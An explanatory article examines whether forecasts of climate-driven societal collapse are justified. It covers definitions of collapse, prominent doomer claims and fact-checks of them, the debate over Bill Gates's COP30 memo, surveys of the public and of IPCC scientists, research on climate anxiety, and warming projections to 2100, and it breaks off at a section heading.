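# Climate doomerism: are forecasts of societal collapse under warming justified?

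## What do climate doomers predict, and who disagrees?

Climate doomerism, also called doomism, is the belief that global warming will bring down organised society, or do something worse, and that this outcome is likely or unavoidable. Many doomers expect the collapse within decades. The belief reached a wide audience in the late 2010s through magazine essays, a self-published paper and a new protest movement, and climate scientists objected almost at once. Most of those scientists think warming is dangerous and want emissions cut fast, but they disagree with doomers about how bad the outcome will be and how certain anyone can be of it. Much of the public dispute comes from confusing these two questions.

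### Warming, scenarios and vulnerability

Climate scientists express global warming as the rise in average surface temperature since the late 19th century. The figure sounds small because it averages the whole planet, including the oceans. Land warms faster than sea, so most people experience more warming than the global figure. The years 2023 to 2025 averaged above 1.5°C on this measure (Spratt, 2026, *Could Four Billion People Die at 3°C?*). Present policies point to between 2 and 3°C by 2100.

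To look that far ahead, researchers feed climate models an emissions scenario, which is an assumed future path of greenhouse gas emissions. The models estimate roughly how much the planet would warm if emissions followed that path, but they don't estimate how likely the path is. Much of the most frightening research uses scenarios with very high emissions, and readers easily mistake the results for forecasts.

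Temperature alone is also a poor guide to how many people suffer. The damage from a hazard, such as a heatwave or flood, depends on exposure (who and what lies in its path) and vulnerability (how badly they fare). Spratt, an Australian writer who is himself alarmed about the climate, gives the Gulf states as an example. Outdoor heat there is becoming unliveable, but oil and gas revenue pays for desalination, constant air conditioning, floodlit beaches for night use and imports of almost all the food, so vulnerability is fairly low despite the extreme hazard. Measures like these, which reduce the harm from a given amount of warming, are called adaptation, and a poor country facing the same heat could afford far less of it. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) adds a fourth factor, which is how people and governments respond. For example, a government that bans food exports after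 a bad harvest can pass the shortage on to countries whose own crops were fine.

Any forecast of collapse is therefore a forecast about wealth, institutions and political choices as well as about heat.

### What counts as collapse

The word "collapse" causes more confusion than any of these terms. Kemp and colleagues, who want the worst outcomes studied, argue that unclear language undermines the discussion. They define societal collapse as serious political fragmentation or state failure, together with a fairly rapid, lasting and large loss of capital and "systems identity", roughly the features that make a society recognisably itself. Mass death may follow, but the definition does not require it.

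Kemp and colleagues use separate terms for mass death. "Global catastrophic risk" is the probability of losing 25% of the world's population, along with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, within a stated period of years or decades. "Global decimation risk" has the same definition but a threshold of 10%. In a world of a little over eight billion people, the thresholds are about two billion and 800 million deaths. They chose 10% to mark a loss that has some precedent and 25% to mark one that has none, and they concede that the thresholds are "partly arbitrary". They also label warming of 3°C or more by 2100 "extreme climate change". The upper end of the warming range projected under present policies is at the edge of that category.

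Three philosophers start from government instead. Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo (2022), in *Climate change and the threat to civilization*, say that a civilisation has collapsed when it can no longer keep up the essential functions of governance, above all security, the rule of law and the supply of necessities such as food and water. They then describe three scenarios of rising severity:

- **Local collapse.** Particular vulnerable places fail while the rest of the world largely adapts. Their example is the Syrian civil war, which some researchers have linked to a drought that warming made more likely.
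- **The broken world.** Cities and sometimes whole countries collapse in many places. Some large cities and national governments survive, but they live with persistent shortages of food and water. The name comes from the philosopher Tim Mulgan.
- **Global collapse.** People have all but abandoned every large city, no functioning nation state remains, and the world's population has fallen significantly.

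Steel and colleagues describe the worst case as a slow process that starts in the weakest places and could take a century or more to reach the strongest. They say the scenarios "are not predictions".

Two people can thus agree that climate change will cause collapse while one means a civil war in a single country and the other means the end of cities everywhere. A forecast of local collapse is easy to defend because states sometimes fail even without climate change, but global collapse has never happened. Showing that local collapse is likely therefore leaves most of the case for global collapse still to be made.

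### A ladder of claims

Laid out in order, the things people say about warming and society form a ladder:

1. Warming does serious harm.
2. Warming helps to bring down some states.
3. Global collapse is possible.
4. Global collapse is likely.
5. Global collapse is certain, whatever anyone now does.
6. Humanity dies out.

Doomerism begins when a forecast calls collapse "likely" rather than "possible". The ladder ranks forecasts by both the severity of the outcome and the speaker's confidence in it. Global collapse is a worse outcome than failed states, but moving from "possible" to "likely" to "certain" raises only the confidence. Evidence that an outcome would be terrible does not justify more confidence that it will happen.

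The best-known work of climate doomerism is "The Uninhabitable Earth", which the journalist David Wallace-Wells published in *New York* magazine in July 2017. It became the magazine's most-read story. Wallace-Wells wrote of famine, intolerable heat, failing economies and perpetual war, and warned that parts of the planet could become close to uninhabitable by the end of the century unless people changed course. This warning was conditional and milder than the essay's title, though many readers took it as something stronger. Fourteen scientists rated the essay's credibility as low on the fact-checking site Climate Feedback, according to The Independent's *Climate change doomsday warning of ‘rolling death smog’ and 'perpetual war'*. The climatologist Michael Mann objected that it gave an "overly bleak picture by overstating some of the science".

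Five years later Wallace-Wells wrote a second long article, "Beyond Catastrophe", for *The New York Times Magazine*. By then clean energy had spread and projections of warming had come down. His own forecast had also become less severe, though he still expected serious harm. When WBUR (2022) asked whether the world was heading for an uninhabitable earth, he answered, "I wouldn't say an uninhabitable earth", but added that some places are already hard to live in and that things will get worse. Around the same time, the radio programme Fresh Air introduced him as someone who still thinks people should be alarmed.

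In "What If We Stopped Pretending?", published in *The New Yorker* in September 2019, the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued that people can no longer prevent a climate apocalypse and should admit it. He still saw a case for cutting emissions, but he treated 2°C of warming as a point of no return. Climate Feedback's reviewers faulted him on tipping points, the thresholds past which parts of the climate system keep changing on their own.

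Roger Hallam, a co-founder of the protest group Extinction Rebellion, told BBC News in August 2019 that science predicts "the slaughter, death, and starvation of 6 billion people this century". His manifesto of the same year put the figure at six to seven billion deaths and credited it to "one recent scientific opinion", according to the climate scientists' blog RealClimate.

Science Feedback rated the prediction "incorrect" in *Prediction by Extinction Rebellion's Roger Hallam*. Ken Caldeira of the Carnegie Institution knew of no model run or analysis in the good peer-reviewed literature that gave starvation on that scale any substantial probability. Amber Kerr, who studies agriculture at the University of California, Davis, found it hard to imagine hunger killing more than tens of millions of people or, at most, the low hundreds of millions, even with bad politics and a 10 to 20% drop in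 staple yields. She called that prospect gravely alarming in its own right.

One reviewer, Peter Kalmus, a data scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, dissented in part. He agreed with the other reviewers that science does not predict six billion deaths, but he declined to rate the claim because he did not see how anyone could confidently rule out such a toll. He pointed out that models have tended to underestimate the melting of ice sheets and that a war brought on by climate change might go nuclear. This is a fair defence of the view that six billion deaths are possible, but Hallam had claimed that science predicts them. In a later interview, Hallam moved from prediction to certainty, describing a billion deaths as "effectively locked in".

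### The four billion and the eight billion

Hallam returned in March 2026 with a campaign called 4 Billion Dead. *4BD Launch Event* (Simmens, 2026), an announcement sent to a climate mailing list, describes the campaign as claiming that four billion people risk dying by mid-century, though Simmens also writes of not being "a big fan" of such claims. Hallam attributes the number to the British insurance industry, citing two billion deaths at 2°C and four billion at 3°C.

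In climatetippingpoints.info's *Fact-Check* (2026), David Armstrong McKay, a climate scientist at the University of Sussex, traced the death figures to *Planetary Solvency*, a 2025 report by the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and the University of Exeter. They appear in an appendix, in a table that shows how a dashboard of climate risks might work. The report labels the table illustrative and "not a prediction or central scenario". One of the report's authors confirmed to Armstrong McKay that no specific scientific analysis lay behind the figures. Newspapers had reported them much as if they were estimates, so some people who repeated them made an honest mistake.

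Spratt, who does not want to play down the danger, calculated that four billion deaths between now and about 2075 would mean 80 million a year. Two billion by 2040, when he expects the world to reach 2°C, would mean about 130 million a year, roughly twice the number of people who now die annually of all causes. He calls that figure "simply not credible". He is more open to deaths in the billions at 3°C, as a plausible worst case or as a toll spread over many centuries of rising seas. He also cites a review by Joshua Pearce and Richard Parncutt that puts the deaths from 2°C of warming at about a billion over the next century, with a range from 300 million to three billion. Their estimate uses a rule of thumb that every 1,000 tons of fossil carbon burned causes one future premature death, and Spratt doubts that this linear relationship will hold later in the century.

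The most-quoted remark by a senior scientist was misreported. In May 2019 *The Guardian* interviewed Johan Rockström, the Swedish scientist who directs the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, about a world 4°C warmer. The paper reported him as finding it difficult to see how such a world could accommodate "a billion people or even half of that". Rockström had said "eight billion people or maybe even half of that". *The Guardian* corrected the line that November, after six months in which it had been the leading authority cited for predictions of mass death.

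Extinction Rebellion's *Time(s) to stop misleading the public* takes the corrected sentence to imply the loss of billions of lives, which is a natural reading. But Rockström was giving a personal judgement about how many people the planet could support, as climatetippingpoints.info observes, and it was not based on a study of deaths. He also expected a rich minority to go on living modern lives in a "turbulent, conflict-ridden world", which resembles Steel and colleagues' broken world more than global collapse. And he was speaking of 4°C of warming, well above the 2 to 3°C expected under present policies.

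### Who stands where

Hallam and Franzen expect collapse, as does Jem Bendell, a British academic whose self-published paper "Deep Adaptation" tells readers to prepare for it. Their best argument is that official science understates the danger. Much of the evidence for this comes from people who do not expect collapse. Kemp and colleagues describe a culture of caution among climate scientists, reinforced by the consensus procedures of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses the research. They find that the panel's reports give warming of 3°C and above less attention than its likelihood warrants. Emissions have also kept rising through three decades of negotiation. These are good reasons to think the risk is higher than the official summaries suggest, but they do not establish how much higher, or that collapse is likely.

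A second camp, which includes Kemp and Steel, wants scholars to investigate collapse but declines to predict it. *Climate Endgame* sets out a research agenda and argues that prudent risk management has to consider the worst cases. According to Spratt, Kemp has confirmed that the paper does not forecast deaths. Steel and colleagues find "no solid basis at present" for dismissing even global collapse as too unlikely to consider. They warn equally firmly against a bias towards doom-saying, and they want researchers to study collapse alongside successful adaptation. For example, some sinking coastal cities have built sea defences and extended their shorelines outwards, when people might have been expected to leave. This camp claims that global collapse is possible, but doomers often cite its papers as evidence that collapse is likely.

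Many prominent climate scientists reject doom but still press for rapid emission cuts. Mann criticized Wallace-Wells in 2017 and has argued against complacency since. Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at the research group Berkeley Earth, explains the reasoning in *On the Gates climate memo*, his own essay reposted by Skeptical Science. He writes that projected warming for 2100 has fallen from about 3.5°C a decade ago to about 2.7°C, largely because of cheap clean energy. But nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate will respond, so warming could reach 3.7°C or more even when the projection is 2.7°C. He therefore treats emission cuts as a hedge worth paying for even if the worst never happens. He quotes the late climatologist Stephen Schneider, who said that "the end of the world" and "good for you" are the two least likely outcomes.

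The last camp accepts that people are warming the planet but thinks the danger is overstated. The economist Richard Tol has argued from surveys of damage estimates that a century of climate change reduces welfare by about as much as losing a year or so of economic growth. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, holds that research on impacts has relied on implausibly high emissions scenarios, and that disaster losses have risen mainly because there is more property to destroy. Hulme (2025), a human geographer, argues in *Three Tough Truths About Climate* that the risk is real but relative, that "it is not existential", and that global temperature makes a poor target for policy. These writers and Hausfather roughly agree that disaster is unlikely, and differ mostly in how much they would pay to avoid it.

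### The Gates memo

Bill Gates, the Microsoft co-founder, who has put billions into clean energy and global health, joined this debate on 28 October 2025 with a memo to those attending COP30, the United Nations climate summit held in Brazil two weeks later. In *Three tough truths about climate*, Gates (2025) rejects a "doomsday view" in which climate change will "decimate civilization" within a few decades and nothing matters more than limiting the rise in temperature. He expects warming of 2 to 3°C by 2100, with serious consequences, above all for the poor, but thinks people will be able to "live and thrive in most places on Earth". He argues that poverty and disease will remain bigger threats to most poor people than the climate. With rich countries cutting aid, he wants money to go where it prevents the most suffering. He also writes that every tenth of a degree of avoided warming is "hugely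 beneficial", which much of the coverage left out. President Trump praised the memo, and Gates replied that Trump had misread it, The Independent reported.

Gates' central claim is that climate change "will not lead to humanity's demise". Several scientists called this a straw man. In Covering Climate Now's panel discussion *The Bill Gates Memo* (2025), Katharine Hayhoe, chief scientist of The Nature Conservancy, said that Gates was not wrong, but that she had never seen a paper predicting human extinction from climate change in this century or the next couple. Daniel Swain, a climate scientist at the University of California, called the framing a false binary because many bad outcomes lie between "no problem" and the end of the world.

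They had a point, because Gates describes a doomsday view about civilisation but most firmly denies that humans will go extinct. Ruling out extinction does not rule out global collapse, let alone the failure of some states. His remark about people thriving in most places does bear on global collapse, but he asserts it without arguing for it, and argues instead about aid budgets and technology. The scientists responded mostly about extinction and suffering, so hardly anyone on either side addressed global collapse.

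The doomsday view, as Gates words it, also combines a forecast with a priority, and a person can hold one without the other. In *How to Measure Climate Progress*, for example, the climate economist Gernot Wagner dismisses the opening of Gates's memo as a strawman but agrees that little matters more than limiting warming.

The rest of the dispute was about money. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Mann accused Gates of seeing a technical fix for every problem (Mann (2025), in *Michael Mann to Bill Gates*). In Axios' *How Bill Gates is reframing the climate change debate* (2025), Hayhoe called the content "mostly really great" but said she would have framed it very differently. She objected that Gates treats climate change as one more bucket to fill, after hunger and disease, when it is the hole in every bucket. Hausfather doubted that much money could be redirected. The world spent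 more than $2 trillion on clean energy in 2024, nearly all of it in middle-income and rich countries on their own power supplies and vehicles, and a government that cancels a solar subsidy at home is unlikely to spend the savings on malaria clinics abroad. He largely agreed with Gates that money spent in the poorest countries, which emit very little, should go to adaptation and development first.

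## How many people and how many scientists expect collapse?

More than half of the young people in the best-known international survey said that climate change makes them think humanity is doomed. Many climate scientists are pessimistic too. But pollsters have seldom asked either group how likely they think collapse is or when they expect it, so these surveys are less informative about doomerism than people often assume.

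### Surveys of the public

Hickman, Marks and colleagues (2021), in *Climate anxiety in children and young people*, surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, with 1,000 in each of ten countries. They asked, "Does climate change make you think any of the following?" and listed seven negative thoughts, each of which people could answer with yes, no or prefer not to say. Of the respondents, 55.7% said yes to "humanity is doomed" and 40.7% said no. The share saying yes was highest in India (74%) and the Philippines (73%). In the United States, Finland and Nigeria, more people said no than yes.

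The market research firm Kantar recruited participants from its online panels, whose members earn points for completing surveys. Kantar told them how long the survey would take but not what it was about, which should have reduced the tendency for people with strong views on the climate to opt in. However, 15,543 people started the survey and 10,000 finished, and some of those who dropped out may have done so when they saw the subject. Respondents needed internet access and sometimes English, so the Indian and Nigerian samples probably overrepresent better-off people. Hickman and colleagues also warn that the combined figure doesn't represent the world, because it counts every country equally regardless of population. The campaign group Avaaz paid for the survey and arranged the fieldwork, but took no part in the analysis.

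The wording is a bigger problem than the sample. People can have a thought without expecting it to come true, and the question gives no date or probability. Hickman and colleagues concede that a yes/no format can inflate agreement, since some people tend to say yes to any survey question. That tendency can't explain all of the agreement, because only 31% said yes when asked whether climate change made them feel optimistic.

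Other answers in the same survey suggest that many respondents did not mean "doomed" literally. In the UK, 51% said humanity is doomed, but only 39% thought climate change would threaten their own family's economic, social or physical security. Across the ten countries, 39% said climate change made them hesitant to have children, which means many of those who called humanity doomed were not hesitant. Most of these young people expect a bleak future, but the survey can't show how many expect society to collapse.

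A European and American poll came closer to asking. In October 2019 the French polling firm Ifop questioned about a thousand adults online in each of five countries for the Fondation Jean-Jaurès, a think tank. Ifop told them that some people think civilisation as we know it will collapse in the years to come, and asked whether they agreed. It also asked those who agreed when they expected this to happen. Cassely and Fourquet (2020), in *La France : patrie de la collapsologie ?*, report the results:

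| Country | Agree | Agree and expect it within 20 years | Agree, under 35 | Agree, 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 71% | 29% | 83% | 59% |
| France | 65% | 35% | 59% | 62% |
| Britain | 56% | 18% | 69% | 44% |
| United States | 52% | 19% | 63% | 41% |
| Germany | 39% | 22% | 43% | 28% |

Over half of Britons agreed with the statement, but when asked for a date, fewer than one in five expected collapse within 20 years.

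The statement also did not mention the climate. Ifop asked those who agreed with it for the most likely cause, and 27% of them in France, or about 18% of all French adults, chose an answer that combined global warming with overconsumption. Another 32% of the French respondents who had agreed that civilisation will collapse then chose an answer that ruled out sudden collapse and predicted a gradual worsening of living conditions instead. Smaller groups blamed uncontrolled migration (15%) or civil war and social tension (14%).

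Cassely and Fourquet treat agreement as a measure of general pessimism about one's country, and the differences by politics and income support this interpretation. In Germany, 57% of supporters of the far-right AfD agreed, against 23% of supporters of the centre-left SPD. In France, 50% of the well off agreed, compared with 75% of people on modest incomes and 64% of the poorest. People also tended to name causes that their political side already emphasized. Among Americans who expected collapse, 49% of Democrats blamed warming and overconsumption, compared with 16% of Republicans, who more often named civil war.

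Recent American polls mostly ask about emotions and "catastrophic" effects. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), from the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University, found that 64% of American adults said they were at least somewhat worried about global warming in November 2025. Forty percent felt hopeless about it, up six points since the spring, while 37% felt hopeful. People may feel hopeless because they expect collapse, or because they expect governments to do nothing about a serious problem.

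YouGov's *Nearly half of Americans think they will see catastrophic impacts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 nearly half of Americans thought they would see catastrophic effects of climate change in their lifetimes. A respondent could reasonably say yes with a deadly flood or wildfire in mind rather than societal collapse. Answers to such questions also change faster than the evidence. Between May and December 2025, the share of Republicans who thought climate change was likely to do serious damage to the global economy fell from 48% to 29%, according to YouGov's *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful*. Among Democrats, the December figure was 82%. The two polls offered different lists of outcomes, which may explain part of the fall among Republicans.

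Climate change ranked eleventh in the polling firm Ipsos's tracking survey of what worries the world, according to its report *People and Climate Change* (2026), although 59% of people across 31 countries wanted their own country to do more about it. People who expected climate change to make society collapse within a few decades would presumably rank it near the top of their worries.

No poll gives a reliable count of climate doomers. The French figures are the most useful guide. They suggest that in 2019 fewer than one in five adults in France, one of the gloomiest countries polled, expected civilisation to collapse from environmental causes.

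### Surveys of climate scientists

In October 2021 the journal *Nature* sent an anonymous survey to the 233 living scientists who wrote the IPCC's newest report on the physical science of climate change, and 92 replied. *Top Climate Scientists Are Skeptical That Nations Will Rein in Global Warming* (2021), Scientific American's reprint of *Nature*'s article, reports that six in ten respondents expected at least 3°C of warming by 2100 and 88% called global warming a crisis. More than 60% said it caused them anxiety, grief or other distress. Just under half had reconsidered a major life decision, such as where to live or whether to have children. The Irish magazine Village (2022) adds that 82% expected to see "catastrophic impacts of climate change" in their lifetimes.

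*Nature* also interviewed some of the authors. Paola Arias, a climate scientist in Medellín, Colombia, doubted that her government could handle the mass migration and civil unrest she expected. Charles Koven of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California was more hopeful, partly because clean energy had become cheap and partly because newer research suggests that temperatures will level off soon after emissions stop.

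A year later, Wynes, Davis and colleagues ran a larger survey, reported in *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* (2024). They contacted 909 IPCC authors in late 2022 and received 211 replies. The median respondent expected warming to peak at 2.7°C by 2100, in line with projections for existing policies, and 86% expected more than 2°C. The chance of reaching 3°C was at least 50% according to 58% of respondents. Authors who study the impacts of climate change gave a median chance of 60%, while those who study ways to cut emissions gave 40%. Wynes and colleagues also cite a 2024 survey by *The Guardian*, in which 77% of IPCC authors and editors expected at least 2.5°C.

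These are forecasts of temperature. Wynes and colleagues asked about peak warming, the chance of 3°C, when the world will reach net zero carbon dioxide emissions, and how much carbon dioxide people will be removing from the air in 2050. *Nature*'s question about catastrophic impacts came closer to collapse but has the same weakness as YouGov's, since it doesn't define "catastrophic". A scientist could answer yes and still expect every present-day government to survive. Anyone who cites these surveys as evidence that scientists expect collapse is adding their own assumption that warming would cause it.

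Climate scientists may also have no special insight into that step. *Nature* polled people who study the atmosphere, oceans and ice, few of whom study why states fail. Even the temperature forecasts depend partly on politics. Damon Matthews, one of the researchers on the Wynes survey, told the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability that policy and social change will determine how quickly emissions drop, and that "the full range of outcomes is still very much on the table".

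If pessimistic scientists were more likely to reply, these surveys would overstate how pessimistic scientists are. About 55 of *Nature*'s 92 respondents, or six in ten, expected at least 3°C of warming. In the extreme case where everyone who didn't reply expected less than that, the true share among the scientists contacted would be only about 24%. Wynes and colleagues reweighted the replies to their survey to match the IPCC's mix of genders, continents and working groups, which hardly changed the averages. But this wouldn't correct for pessimists being more likely to reply.

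Comparing the two surveys gives weak evidence that pessimists were not much more likely to reply. About 40% of scientists answered *Nature*'s survey and 23% answered the one by Wynes and colleagues, yet in both, close to six in ten respondents thought 3°C at least as likely as not. If pessimists had been much keener to reply, the survey with the lower response rate would probably have found more pessimism. The distress figures are more suspect, because a scientist who loses sleep over the climate has an extra reason to answer questions about it, and two-thirds of *Nature*'s respondents already took part in climate advocacy.

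Wording seems to affect experts as well. In the Wynes survey, the median respondent expected net zero emissions in 2075, which fits scenarios with about 2°C of warming, but the median warming forecast was 2.7°C. Wynes and colleagues suggest several possible explanations, including that respondents think climate models underestimate warming, or that they answered more optimistically when the question was about success.

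In the same survey, Wynes and colleagues asked each respondent to guess the average answer of other IPCC authors. The guesses closely followed the respondents' own views (a correlation of 0.72 for the chance of reaching 3°C), so those at either extreme tended to think their opinion was close to the average. A scientist who says that colleagues privately expect the worst may therefore be sincere but mistaken.

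The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, surveyed nearly 450 specialists in international politics, a field closer to the question of collapse. Fewer than before called climate change an urgent global security threat, though many still expected conflict over water in the near term, according to Semafor's *Fewer experts see climate change as global security threat, survey finds* (2026). The decline may partly reflect how many other threats they now have to consider.

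### What gloomy messages and climate anxiety do

Much of the argument about doomerism is over whether it makes people give up, as critics say, or prompts them to act, as defenders say. That is a separate question from whether the forecasts are true, because a false forecast can spur people to act and a true one can make them give up.

In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues compared eleven short exercises with a control condition in an experiment with about 59,000 participants in 63 countries. One exercise presented grim facts about climate impacts in a "doom and gloom" style. They measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share climate information, and effort on a tedious task that paid for tree planting.

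The gloomy text increased information sharing by about 12%, more than any other exercise. This fits the huge readership of "The Uninhabitable Earth". Making climate change feel closer to home increased belief the most, and writing a letter to someone in a future generation increased policy support the most, but both gains were less than 3%. None of the eleven exercises increased effort on the tree-planting task, and several reduced it.

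Gloomy messages spread well but, on this evidence, do not get people to do more work. The experiment measured only the effect of a few minutes' reading, and someone who has believed in collapse for years may behave differently. Grim facts also differ from the claim that collapse is certain whatever anyone does, and that claim is the part of doomerism most likely to discourage action.

Research on climate anxiety looks at longer-lasting feelings, but researchers define "climate anxiety", "worry" and "distress" inconsistently and with overlapping meanings, according to the review *Climate change-related anxiety and worry in children, adolescents, and young adults*. In the ten-country survey, 59% of young people were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it affected their daily lives. Hickman and colleagues did not measure mental health,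 so they could not say how many of these people were unwell. The researchers regard climate anxiety as a rational response to a real danger.

They did find that people with more negative thoughts about the climate reported more disruption to their lives, with a modest correlation of 0.32. Negative thoughts were more strongly correlated with feeling betrayed by governments, at 0.47, and this link remained, though weaker, when they compared people who were equally worried. Neither result shows which came first. Research on young Californians, cited in *Hope and Fear*, links stress about the climate to psychological distress and suicidal thoughts, but has the same limitation. Anxiety about the climate may make people ill, or people who are already unwell may be more pessimistic about the climate.

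*Estimating the impacts of climate distress amongst an Australian youth population*, which followed young people for a year, suggests that powerlessness is more common than despair. Participants endorsed the emotion "concerned" most strongly, followed by "worried" and "powerless", while "hopeless" was among the weakest. Their overall distress was in the middle of the scale and barely changed over the year. But 71.5% did not believe that their own actions were making a difference. Someone can think that without believing in collapse, because one person's emissions are so small.

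*Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents* summarises research in which intense anxiety sometimes leads to paralysis but more often goes with greater engagement, particularly when people also have hope and ways of coping. Part of this link may exist because people who care a lot about the climate are both more anxious and more active. Even so, the link is evidence against the simple claim that frightening people makes them give up. The stronger worry about doomerism is that it removes the hope that seems to turn anxiety into action.

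Hannah Ritchie, a data scientist who writes about the environment, responded to the ten-country survey by arguing that adults should tell young people a different story (Ritchie, in *Young people feel like they have no future due to climate change*). Others, including Franzen, think the public already hears too much hope. Hickman and colleagues, who are not doomers, write that adults must acknowledge the obstacles before offering hope. If the danger is as great as these writers believe, reassurance could lead people to prepare too little, and young people who later learn the truth would have good reason to feel betrayed.

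Wynes and colleagues found slight evidence of the caution that Kemp and colleagues describe among climate scientists. Survey respondents thought their peers were a little more optimistic about net zero and carbon removal than those peers really were, as one might expect if scientists were keeping their darker views to themselves. But the typical respondent guessed that colleagues expected 2.7°C of warming, which is exactly what they did expect.

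## How much warming is likely by 2100?

If governments keep their present climate policies unchanged, the world will most likely warm by 2.5 to 3°C by 2100. The chance of 4°C by then is only around 3%. The very high emissions scenario behind many of the most alarming studies is no longer plausible. But under present policies the temperature would still be rising in 2100, so the chance of more extreme warming would grow over the following century.

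### From emissions to temperature

A projection of warming starts with emissions. In 2025 people released greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, give or take 5.5 billion, according to a UN Environment Programme (UNEP) summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). To produce scenarios of future emissions, researchers put assumptions about population, economic growth, the price of technology and government action into computer models of the economy and the energy system. The designers of the newest set of scenarios consider all of them plausible but assign no probability to any of them, according to Hausfather's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026).

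The next step is to convert emissions into concentrations. Oceans, plants and soils absorb a little over half of the carbon dioxide people emit, and the rest stays in the air. The concentration has risen from about 280 parts per million before the industrial era to more than 420 today. Nobody knows whether oceans and land will keep absorbing as large a share, because warmer water holds less carbon dioxide and warmer soils release more of it. Earlier rounds of the main international modelling exercise left out this uncertainty because every model used the same concentrations. In the new round, models that simulate the carbon cycle will calculate the concentrations themselves.

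Concentrations then determine how much heat the air traps. Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds roughly the same amount of warming, so going from 280 to 560 parts per million has about the same effect as going from 560 to 1,120. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from one doubling. If S stands for the sensitivity, C for the concentration and C₀ for the pre-industrial concentration, then:

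eventual warming = S × log₂(C ÷ C₀)

The IPCC's best estimate is that doubling the concentration of carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by 3°C, and it considers a value between 2 and 5°C very likely. At 420 parts per million, the concentration is 1.5 times its preindustrial level. Because warming depends on the logarithm of the concentration, carbon dioxide alone would eventually warm the planet at this level by about 1.8°C if a doubling causes 3°C, by 1.2°C if it causes 2°C, and by 2.9°C if it causes 5°C. Clouds cause much of this uncertainty because they both reflect sunlight and trap heat, and their changes in a warmer world are hard to model.

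The eventual warming can take centuries to arrive because the deep ocean warms slowly. In the meantime, methane and other gases add to the warming, while fine particles of air pollution, called aerosols, offset some of it by reflecting sunlight. Climate Action Tracker, a research group that assesses governments' climate policies, estimates in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) that warming had reached 1.3°C in 2024. This figure is lower than the 1.5°C average for 2023 to 2025 because it leaves out most of the natural variation from year to year.

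Total carbon dioxide emissions give a rough check on warming projections. The IPCC estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds about 0.45°C. In the new scenario closest to present policies, people emit about 2,800 billion tonnes between 2024 and 2100, which would add 1.3°C to the 1.3°C of warming so far, for a total of 2.6°C. Hausfather's fuller calculation, which also includes other gases and aerosols, gives 2.9°C.

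For that calculation he used a simple climate model with 841 settings, chosen to match the IPCC's range for climate sensitivity and the warming seen so far. The table shows his results for five of the seven new scenarios and for the highest of the previous set.

| Scenario | What happens | CO₂ emitted 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 (central estimate) | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
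| Very low | Fastest plausible cuts | 310 | 1.6°C | 1.1–2.5°C |
| Low | Policy strengthens rapidly | 673 | 1.8°C | 1.3–2.7°C |
| Medium-low | Present policies until 2040, then cuts | 1,757 | 2.3°C | 1.7–3.3°C |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9°C | 2.2–3.9°C |
| High | Governments roll policies back | 3,820 | 3.3°C | 2.6–4.4°C |
| SSP5-8.5 (old) | Coal expands all century | about 7,600 | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.2°C |

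The central estimates for the new scenarios run from 1.6 to 3.3°C, depending on what people do. The medium scenario alone has a range just as wide, 1.7°C, solely because of uncertainty about how the planet will respond.

### Where present policies lead

UNEP's annual Emissions Gap Report compares emissions with the world's climate targets. The edition of 21 October 2026 projects warming of 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries fully deliver their latest pledges, as Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports.

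UNEP's figure of 2.8°C is the level that warming has a 66% chance of staying below, according to *Emissions Gap Report 2026*, an article on a German clean technology site (Jendrischik, 2026), so it is higher than UNEP's central estimate. UNEP also gives a 10% chance of more than 3.4°C. If the probabilities roughly follow a bell curve, those two figures imply a central estimate of about 2.5°C.

Climate Action Tracker estimates 2.7°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, with a range of 2.2 to 3.4°C. Including Hausfather's 2.9°C, the three central estimates are within half a degree of each other. They differ partly because "current policies" is ambiguous. Few laws cover the 2070s, so each group has to decide how a policy written for 2030 would affect emissions over the rest of the century.

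In 2015, Climate Action Tracker projected 3.6°C of warming by 2100. Its estimate had fallen to 2.7°C by 2021, stayed there through 2024, dipped to 2.6°C in 2025 and is now back at 2.7°C, according to *World goes over climate cliff* (Beament, 2026). The group attributes the latest rise mostly to updated data rather than new policies, and says collective action has stalled for five years.

UNEP's projection of warming by 2100 under current policies fell from 3.1°C in its 2024 report to 2.8°C in its 2025 report. PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) attributes about 0.1°C of that drop to changes in method. The projection did not fall again in 2026, and the one under countries' pledges rose from 2.3–2.5°C to 2.6°C. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist at Imperial College London who contributed to the report, mainly blames the rollback of climate policy in the United States. UNEP would expect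 2.1°C if countries met every pledge, including long-term net-zero promises.

Growth in emissions has slowed from an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), and in 2025 emissions were about level. That may not be the start of a decline, because emissions from burning fossil fuels still rose and a quieter year for wildfires helped offset the increase. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others added 7.2 billion. But clean sources met all the growth in the world's electricity demand in 2025, and Climate Action Tracker thinks global emissions could be about to peak.

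This record counts against the claim by some doomers that nothing people do makes a difference, since policy and cheap clean energy lowered the projection by close to a degree in about six years. It also counts against the assumption that the projection will keep falling without further effort.

### The rise and fall of RCP8.5

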